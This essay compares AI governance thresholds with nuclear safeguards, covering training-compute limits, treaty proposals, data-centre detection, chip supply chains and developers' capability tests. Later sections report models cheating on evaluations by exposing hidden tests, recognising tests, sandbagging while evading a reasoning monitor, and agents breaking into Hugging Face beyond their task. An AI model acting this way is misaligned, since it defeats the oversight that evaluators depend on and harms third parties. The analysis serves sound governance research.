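time = computation ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed in use)

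For 16 H100s running at half their full speed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.5) ≈ 1.26 × 10⁸ seconds, or about four years

The length of the run depends on how the chips store numbers. In an 8-bit format an H100 works about twice as fast, so the same run takes two years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses that faster format in its own estimate. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. Its draft treaty counts either the actual operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Plutonium is measured by mass and needs no such rule, but without it a developer could reduce the total number of operations counted by changing the format.

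The table shows how long clusters (groups of linked chips) would take for training runs of different sizes, assuming 16-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization.

| H100s in the cluster | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | 40 years | 400 years | 4,000 years |
| 100 | 8 months | 6 years | 64 years | 640 years |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 8 months | 6 years | 64 years |
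| 10,000 | 2 days | 23 days | 8 months | 6 years |
| 100,000 | 6 hours | 2 days | 23 days | 8 months |

These times have a similar use to the IAEA's conversion times, because they show how long a secret project would have to stay hidden.

### The comparison with uranium enrichment

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) compares the AI and nuclear industries. It likens making chips to mining uranium, and training a model to enriching it. A trained model ends up below or above some level of ability, as uranium ends up low or highly enriched. In both industries the work is long, difficult and expensive, and the products have peaceful and harmful uses.

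Chips are also easier to control than the other things a developer needs. Data, algorithms and finished models are files, which people can copy easily. Chips are physical objects that someone must manufacture, ship, house and power, so a government can count them and block their sale. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares the resources that AI development uses and reaches the same conclusion. Electricity has a large physical footprint but many other uses, and algorithms are specialised but take up almost no space. Large numbers of AI chips are both specialised and bulky, so inspectors could account for them without intruding much on unrelated activities.

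Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) use the comparison for a narrower purpose in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They call uranium the "linchpin of atomic power" and argue that AI chips now have a similar strategic weight. They want high-end chips tracked and kept from terrorists and small pariah states, as governments try to do with fissile material. Between great powers, they expect the threat of sabotage to matter more. The chip controls depend less on the analogy, because a government can keep chips away from terrorists without knowing how many would be dangerous.

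A rule based on an amount of computation relies more heavily on the nuclear comparison, which is looser here. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that centrifuges process uranium, whereas chips process data. A chip therefore corresponds to a centrifuge, and a data centre to an enrichment plant. On this reading, FLOP corresponds to separative work, and AI has no equivalent of the kilogram of nuclear material.

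The IAEA does not define its SQs in separative work, because its inspectors can weigh and sample the enriched uranium itself. Training an AI model produces a file, and inspectors cannot measure its danger in the same way. Separative work also predicts the result much more closely than computation does. Every plant that starts from natural uranium and leaves the same tails needs the same separative work for one SQ of weapon-grade uranium. AI models generally improve fairly predictably with more computation, but two developers who use the same amount can get different results if their data or algorithms differ. No formula gives the amount of computation at which a particular dangerous ability appears.

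### Released models

Training a leading general-purpose model from scratch takes a great deal of computation, so computing power comes close to meeting the test of necessity for these models. But some specialised systems perform impressively after far less training. Sastry and colleagues mention narrow models for military use as a case that would need other kinds of control.

Released weights are a bigger exception. Anybody who downloads a model's published weights can run it without repeating the training, and running one copy takes far less computing power than training. Sastry and colleagues call this a significant threat to any system of control based on chips, because a person with moderate skill could bypass the cost of training.

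A published AI model can be copied without limit, a problem that nuclear safeguards do not face. Information about weapon design has spread, but a state with only that information still lacks the material. A published model is closer to the finished material than to the design information. Thieves can also take unpublished weights over a network. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore treat protecting weights as a separate task from controlling chips.

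Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Their treaty would ban new training above that level. They accept that governments cannot recall the models whose weights are public, so the treaty would also limit how far anyone can improve an existing model by banning further training above 10²³ FLOP.

That limit would be difficult to enforce. The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Running at half capacity, such a cluster could perform 10²³ FLOP in about five months, or half that time in the 8-bit format. Its owner could therefore break the rule on improving existing models within a year, although training a new model up to the main limit would take several years.

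### Thresholds in force

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities". Its developer must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Act allows the figure to be changed but sets no formula for doing so. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026), a review, reports that other researchers had already recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it regularly.

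California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting both the original training and later modifications. Developers of these models must report critical safety incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the same figure, requiring developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. It also covered data centres with very fast internal connections and a capacity above 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly that of 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

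These rules attach duties to large training runs but do not forbid them, so a threshold that is somewhat too low creates some extra work for a developer. Drafters of international treaties have mostly proposed banning training above a certain level, so they need to be more confident in the threshold.

### Treaty proposals a thousandfold apart

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international control of AI, four of which give thresholds. One is by Scher and colleagues. The other three, all from 2025, are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The table converts their limits on computing speed into approximate numbers of H100s.

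| Proposal | Training banned above | Training regulated above | Clusters banned above | Clusters regulated above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | No limit given | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | No limit given | No limit given | No limit given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10,000 H100s | 100 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 100,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s |

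The highest computing threshold for a ban is a thousand times the lowest. By comparison, Cochran and Paine's proposed significant quantity for plutonium differed from the existing one by a factor of eight.

The proposed limits differ partly because people disagree about the danger, but Scher and colleagues say they chose theirs mainly because nobody knows how much training would produce particularly dangerous abilities, and setting the limit too high could be catastrophic. They therefore set it a little below the level of strong 2025 models such as the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Monitoring would begin at 10²² FLOP, because models trained with that much had so far appeared harmless. They describe their numbers as guesses that need further study. They would rather have limited what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities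 before training it.

The limit of 16 H100s has more to do with practicality. A set of that size cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own one. Scher and colleagues say they went no lower partly because inspectors would find smaller clusters even harder to locate, but they accept that the limit might have to drop to eight. The draft also treats chips in separate places as one cluster if they have fast connections or work together on one task, because a developer could otherwise spread a training run over several small sites.

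Like the 16-chip line, the nuclear figures were partly compromises with cost and convenience. But Hafstad started from a weapons laboratory's estimate when he proposed the 20 per cent line, and AI researchers have no comparable estimate of a safe amount of training.

Baker and colleagues define large-scale use of computing power as whatever thousands of high-end AI chips can do over several months, rather than as a fixed number of operations. They leave policymakers to choose a precise threshold and update it. They do not tie the definition to a particular chip, because "today's industrial-grade compute may be a future year's consumer-grade compute". For 2,000 H100s running for three months at 50% utilization, their definition comes to about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the European figure. They also warn that verifying a limit on operations would not show that the limit had reduced the risk.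 This caution suits their subject, which is how to verify a rule that governments have already chosen.

### A requirement that keeps falling

The amount of computation needed for a given result changes because researchers keep finding better algorithms and better data. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. After t years, a result that first took C operations needs:

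computation needed = C ÷ 3ᵗ

If efficiency triples each year, an ability that first takes 10²⁶ FLOP would need 10²⁶ ÷ 81, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, four years later. If efficiency grew sixfold a year, the figure would be 10²⁶ ÷ 1,296, or about 8 × 10²². The sixfold rate only illustrates how sensitive the result is to the trend. Some advances come faster than the average. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

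Gains in training efficiency would make enforcement much harder. Ten thousand H100s running at half capacity need about eight months to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. If efficiency triples every year, a thousand H100s could train an equally capable model in a month after four years. If it grows sixfold every year, 16 could do so in under four months, in a cluster too small for the draft treaty to monitor.

Nuclear material has also become somewhat easier to use, since better weapon designs need less of it, but the IAEA has been able to keep the same significant quantities (SQs) for decades. By contrast, if efficiency triples each year, the computation needed for a given AI ability falls eightfold in less than two years.

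A government that wants to keep a particular ability out of reach has to lower its computing threshold as training becomes more efficient. If it wants to watch only the most advanced models, it has to raise the threshold, because developers keep using more computation. Ansari reports that the computation used for leading models has doubled about every six months, which is why 10²⁵ FLOP covers more and more models. The recommendation to raise the European threshold fits the second purpose, and it would leave out models as capable as those the Act first covered.

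Scher and colleagues take the first approach, but recognise that inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary consumer computers, which they consider undesirable even if it were possible. If efficiency tripled every year, the largest unmonitored cluster would have to shrink from 16 H100s to about five after one year and to less than one after three. They therefore also want to restrict research on better training methods, using inspectors, interviews and protection for whistleblowers. Secrecy about weapon designs similarly limits reductions in the nuclear material needed for a weapon, but the possible reductions are much smaller than those in training computation. A ban on AI research would have to work extremely well to hold a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in place for decades.

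The more common view is that computing thresholds can only delay the spread of AI abilities. Sastry and colleagues expect thresholds to influence when an ability spreads more than whether it does, and recommend that regulators review them at least once a year. Baker and colleagues think inspectors could watch the newest models while governments prepare defences against abilities that will later become cheap. This aim is reasonable, and a threshold that is updated as the industry advances can serve it. It is weaker than the IAEA's aim, because the IAEA does not expect plutonium to become harmless or freely available in ten years.

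### Measuring what the chips have done

Computation is easy to define and, with the operator's cooperation, fairly easy to measure. Cloud companies already record which chips a customer uses and for how long, because they bill by the hour. But current laws depend on what developers report. Ansari found that the European Union, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to check those figures. Developers could also avoid a computing threshold by spreading training across companies or building on an existing model.

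Unlike uranium, chips emit no radiation that inspectors could detect. Their usual outward signs are electricity use, heat and network traffic. Software that classifies these signals has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, but this was in data centres where nobody was trying to deceive it. Electricity use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

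Baker and colleagues propose accountancy modelled partly on the IAEA's. Inspectors would check that the operator's declarations are correct and complete. To find undeclared work, they would estimate the total number of operations from power meters or other sensors and compare it with what the operator declared. The difference corresponds to material unaccounted for in nuclear accountancy.

Estimating that total is difficult because training uses only part of a chip's theoretical speed, commonly about half. An operator could claim to be less efficient than it is and use the spare capacity for a secret run. Inspectors could assume a high efficiency to prevent this, but then an honest operator with badly tuned software would appear to be hiding something.

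Even a small error would matter at a large site. Ten thousand H100s running at half capacity perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. An error of 1 per cent, the upper end of Cochran's range for reprocessing plants, would be 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which exceeds the threshold of the lowest proposed ban. The same error would be negligible against a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP. A strict limit on computation therefore has the same problem at a large data centre as the 8 kg SQ has at a large reprocessing plant.

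Scher and colleagues propose much closer supervision. For every training run above 10²² FLOP, a developer would have to give inspectors access to its code and data in advance and use only approved methods. American and Chinese inspectors would have to be present and agree in writing before the run could start. This supervision would detect more than power meters can, but it would expose trade secrets and possibly state secrets to a rival government.

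Better hardware might reduce the need for such access. Designers could build meters into chips to count operations, or fit sealed devices that check what the chips are doing. The H100 already contains performance counters, but they are meant for finding faults, and a determined operator could tamper with them. Ansari argues that chips need only show evidence of tampering, as IAEA seals do, because making them tamper-proof against a government is unrealistic. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could evade such devices until engineers make substantial progress. They see more immediate value in whistleblowers and interviews, since a large AI project involves hundreds of people who might report a violation.

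### Finding data centres

Inspectors can measure computation only at sites they know about. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that open methods of detecting data centres work well down to about 10,000 H100s, which draw roughly 10 megawatts of electricity. Below that scale, detection quickly becomes much harder.

Large computing sites are easier to identify from outside than small ones, mostly because of their cooling equipment. A site of 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square metres, but it typically needs rows of cooling towers that ordinary buildings of that size do not have. A site of 1,000 chips needs only air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets. An installation of 100 chips fits into a 12-metre container and has no distinguishing features visible from outside. Small sites are also harder to find through electricity records because there are many more of them. An estimated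 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 that draw more than 0.1 megawatts.

The 10,000 figure rests on thin evidence, mainly one open study in which software examined satellite images and found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that level. Intelligence agencies may do better, especially with informants and sales records. But a government trying to hide a larger site could also defeat these methods, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

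Even so, the figure shows which treaty limits inspectors could realistically enforce. Ten thousand H100s would need about six years for 10²⁷ FLOP, so a secret project above the two highest bans would probably need a site large enough to notice. For 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousand chips would need only 23 days, and their building could pass for an ordinary office or supermarket. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors could find sites of 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about 1,000, and think the search might become quite difficult below 100.

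The two problems also make each other worse. A ban at 10²⁷ FLOP may be enforceable today, but after four years of threefold annual gains in efficiency, a developer could reach the same ability with about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A thousand H100s could do that in less than ten months. Lowering the ban to match would put it below the level that can be enforced with open methods.

### The few companies that make the chips

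The strongest reason to think inspectors could overcome these limits is that few companies can make advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that AI chips need. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. By contrast, each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, according to a count cited by Sastry and colleagues.

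The AI supply chain is concentrated at chip production, the equivalent of centrifuge manufacturing. Hundreds of data centres can carry out large training runs, just as any country that had bought enough centrifuges could enrich uranium. But if a treaty tracked every new chip from the factory to a known data centre, inspectors would only have to find the chips made before tracking began. Koopmanschap and Barten consider such tracking feasible. They think governments could halt production if tracking failed, because a factory for advanced chips is currently too large and complex to build in secret.

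The research organisation Epoch AI counted 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It had located sites that held about 15 per cent of the total. Further work could probably trace many of the others, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million would remain unaccounted for. Even a small fraction of these would be enough for a secret project under any of the proposed bans.

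Governments have already used the concentration of chip production to impose export controls. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. These controls work like the nuclear suppliers' restraint and share some of its weaknesses. They do not let the seller check how a buyer uses the chips, and, as Sastry and colleagues warn, they give the excluded country a reason to build its own industry.

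The concentration may therefore not last long enough. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop reliable meters, and another four years to put them into enough of the world's chips. Over those five and a half to eight years, threefold yearly gains would reduce the computation needed for any given ability by a factor of roughly 400 to 6,600.

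## Thresholds based on what an AI model can do

"Direct-use" describes what somebody could make from a material, but inspectors verify it by measuring composition. If a sample is 60 per cent uranium-235, they know from physics what it could be used for and do not have to build a device to find out. Nobody can reliably tell from an AI model's weights whether it could break into a bank's computers, so testers have to give it tasks and see what it manages to do.

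A capability threshold is a rule based on tests of what a model can do, regardless of how much computation went into the model. If computation corresponds to separative work, testing a model corresponds to sampling the enriched product.

### The levels that developers have set

AI companies wrote most of the capability thresholds in use, and they wrote them for their own models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. In each area, the framework requires OpenAI to add safeguards if a model reaches a level called High or a more serious one called Critical.

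On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 1 September, it confirmed the Critical level, its first such designation, in *Path to Astra* (2026). It began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days later.

OpenAI rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn those flaws into working attacks. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. Neither condition contains a number, so OpenAI has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how much defence makes a target "hardened".

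OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on a public set of 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI thought the score might be inflated because, in one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one it recalled from its training. The company therefore built a second set from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. On that set, Astra still did much better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws.

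OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system. The experts could supervise for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra broke the browser's defences after 29 hours, but the experts found that their copy lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to that version. It gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

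Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, got slightly different results. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 hardest-to-fake challenges, which use real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the top category. Either the two groups defined "hardened" differently or OpenAI's experts gave Astra better conditions. OpenAI relied on its own trials, which was the cautious choice.

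The designation is better supported than its wording suggests, because a working attack is easy to confirm. One success against the official browser shows that the model can carry out such an attack, even if it failed elsewhere. Showing that a model has not reached a capability level is much harder.

### Ruling an ability out

Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, with CB-1 covering help with known weapons and CB-2 help with novel ones. According to Anthropic's Transparency Hub, which summarises the company's safety tests, Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, does not reach the higher threshold. The wording implies that it has reached CB-1.

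Anthropic often reaches such findings by comparing a new model with one it has already assessed. In May, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not exceed the capabilities of its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and that catastrophic risks therefore remained low with its existing safeguards. In July, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compared that model with Claude Fable 5 in the same way. This avoids repeating every test, but makes each finding depend on the accuracy of the one before it. *Section 2*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that the model had probably crossed CB-1, that it reached the top of the scale on many tests, and that the overall conclusion involved judgement calls.

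According to the same summary, Anthropic's 2026 policy relies less on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. The company also reworded CB-2. In a passage quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies, it called the change a clarification and said its earlier arguments would hold under either wording. That may be right, but the IAEA has kept its significant quantities unchanged for decades, so outsiders can compare results from different years.

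Earlier decisions drew similar complaints. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a forum post, argued that Anthropic's finding on the autonomy of Claude Opus 4.6 rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, because the tests meant to rule out the ability had become too easy. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic had been right to release the model but that its process was breaking down.

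OpenAI publishes more of its numbers. It cannot test a model by using it to make a biological weapon, so it tests the model for knowledge that a novice would need. The table shows the four tests for its High level.

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
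| Unwritten know-how | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

For three of the tests, the threshold is roughly the score of the 80th-percentile expert in a panel of 12 to 36. In the third row, Astra passes the threshold only if its refusals count as correct answers. It refused many of these questions because OpenAI had trained it to, and OpenAI counts the refusals as correct to avoid underestimating the model. OpenAI treats Astra as High as a precaution, and says that trials in real laboratories might change that conclusion.

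For the Critical level, OpenAI used four tests that ask a model to predict the results of laboratory experiments. Three of the tests are new and based on unpublished data. Astra fell short on all four, and its closest result was 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI set the thresholds for the three new tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It calls these thresholds preliminary and admits that the experiments are less relevant to weapons than the abilities they are meant to represent. The 14 experts had a harder job than the scientists who estimated the significant quantities, because those scientists could start from critical masses and results from weapons tests.

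A test can also contain clues to its answers. OpenAI retired one in which the model had to identify which proteins in each group of five would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some intermediate versions of the model inferred that there was always exactly one from a label containing "single_true" in the software that ran the test.

Even when a model fails every challenge in a well-made test, its true success rate remains quite uncertain. If Irregular's seven top challenges are treated as independent trials and a model has a probability p of solving each, the chance that it solves none is (1 − p)⁷, which stays above 5 per cent until p reaches about 0.35. Seven failures therefore cannot rule out a model that would succeed a third of the time. They also do not show what it could do with better prompts, further training or more time, so OpenAI describes its scores as a lower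 bound.

### One model, three results

METR, a non-profit group that tests AI models, provides the clearest case of an unstable measurement. It estimates a model's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of the tasks that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a test made up of more than a hundred coding tasks, the longest of which take a person about a day.

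In June, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with its standard setup. Sol exploited faults in the test environment or used methods that the task forbade. In one task, its trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed METR's secret tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how it treated these attempts.

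| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. If a law had set its threshold at 40 hours (one working week), Sol would have been below it under the first rule and above it under the other two.

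No way of scoring cheating is clearly correct. Counting it as failure assumes that the model could not have finished the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with programming skill it did not show, although breaking into the test is itself a relevant result for anyone worried about hacking. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

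Nuclear accountants also face large errors, but they can estimate their size in advance from the known accuracy of their instruments, and they agree on what they are measuring. METR considered none of its three figures robust. It still judged, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement.

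METR was also less independent than an IAEA inspector. The IAEA reports to its Board whether or not the inspected state agrees with the findings, whereas METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's communications and legal staff to approve its report. METR says that the review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on confidential information. It also says that the public should not treat its evaluation as formal oversight. Other testers of Astra also depended on the company for access, and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, had access for three days.

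### Models that recognise a test

An AI model can behave differently when it detects a test. The owner of plutonium may also try to deceive an inspector, but the plutonium's weight does not change under inspection. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so testers can count how often that reasoning mentions being tested. Apollo found such remarks in 41 per cent of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting and 51 per cent at the highest, compared with 28 per cent for the older GPT-5.5 at the high setting. It concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour in its tests was not substantial evidence either way.

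A model's ability to detect that it is being tested matters most for tests of behaviour, because the model may behave well for that reason alone. A test of ability goes wrong only if the model also holds back, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI checked whether Astra could sandbag by telling it to. On multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, Astra lowered its score from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a second AI system reading its reasoning recognised fewer than 11 per cent of its deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of those by GPT-5.6 Sol. On a set of programming tasks, the second system caught none of Astra's deliberate mistakes.

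OpenAI writes that if a model tried to sandbag (deliberately underperform) covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". OpenAI has no evidence that Astra sandbags without being instructed to. In its tests, Astra was also much less likely than Sol to break rules, and it never tried to cheat on a test designed to tempt it, while Sol tried in 55 per cent of cases.

METR wrote in June that overt cheating was in one respect reassuring, because it showed that OpenAI could see misbehaviour and would report it. METR would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, since it might have learned to avoid detection. Astra fits that description. It commits fewer violations, remarks more often about being tested and has better control over what its reasoning reveals. Better training would also reduce violations, and OpenAI believes this is the explanation, but the published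 tests cannot fully separate the two explanations.

### Does the inspector have to be as capable as the model?

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six systems of oversight, including the IAEA's, and argues that the nuclear model depends on inspectors being able to count centrifuges and measure isotopes without being able to make either. AI lacks this feature, because Rost writes that verifying a capability requires an inspector as capable as the system being inspected. Tests can show that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one, so a proposal for an "IAEA for AI" that ignores this would copy the institution without the knowledge that makes it work.

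The second half of the argument is sound for a single model, though it slightly overstates what the IAEA can establish. Inspectors can open every can in a store and confirm that none is empty, while no list of tasks can cover everything a model might do. But the IAEA cannot prove that a country has no hidden plant either, as Iraq showed.

Rost's claim about the inspector's ability is too strong, because checking a result is often much easier than producing it. Few people could have found the flaws that Astra used against the browser, but anyone competent could see that the attack ran. Testers do need comparable ability to invent tasks hard enough to reveal a model's limit, notice when it has cheated, and tell whether a failure was deliberate. The tests of Sol and Astra were weakest in these areas, which become harder as models improve. Testers can use other AI systems to help, as OpenAI does,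 but then they have to trust those systems too.

### Why an imprecise test may still be the better one

None of this makes computation a better criterion, because computation can be measured precisely but doesn't show what a model can do. Regulators have to keep lowering a computing threshold as training becomes more efficient, but a rule against releasing unprotected models that can break into hardened systems would need no such adjustment. It would also cover abilities that come from the tools around a model. In the browser trial, Astra could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants, an ability that isn't reflected in the number of training operations.

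Capability thresholds also address a common objection to comparing AI with nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of such comparisons object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. A computing threshold treats a large translation model the same as a large model for attacking networks. A capability threshold applies only to the dangerous ability, so it interferes less with useful work.

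Once testers have ruled out cheating and remembered answers, passing a test is strong evidence that a model has a capability, but failing is only weak evidence that the model lacks it. A government can therefore use successes to identify models that need protection now, but it would be unwise to drop its precautions because a model failed.

Several proposals therefore combine the two measures. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that regulators should use computation as an initial filter. Developers would notify the authorities of any training run above a set amount of computation. Models above that amount would then go through tests and a risk assessment, which would determine the safeguards they needed. Computation suits the first step because developers can estimate it before training starts and outsiders can check it. It should not determine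 the safeguards by itself because it is only a rough guide to risk.

Existing laws already work partly in this way. Under the European Union's AI Act, the developer of a model above the computing threshold has to assess its risks, but can also argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The European Commission can designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk on other grounds. California requires large developers to include thresholds for dangerous capabilities in their safety frameworks, but each developer chooses its own thresholds.

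The second step cannot correct a mistake in the first, because nobody tests a model that falls below the filter. As training becomes more efficient, more of the models with a dangerous ability will fall below it. Regulators could lower the filter, but more models would then need testing. Good tests also stop being useful quickly. OpenAI retired its earlier cyber tests because its models had reached the top of the scale, and developing new tests takes experts, unpublished data and time.

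Unlike testing, the filter works before the model exists. A test comes after at least part of the training, and the test itself can do harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test went beyond their assigned task and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then tightened its controls on both training and testing. With advance notice of a large training run, a regulator would know which developers need such controls in place before the first test begins.
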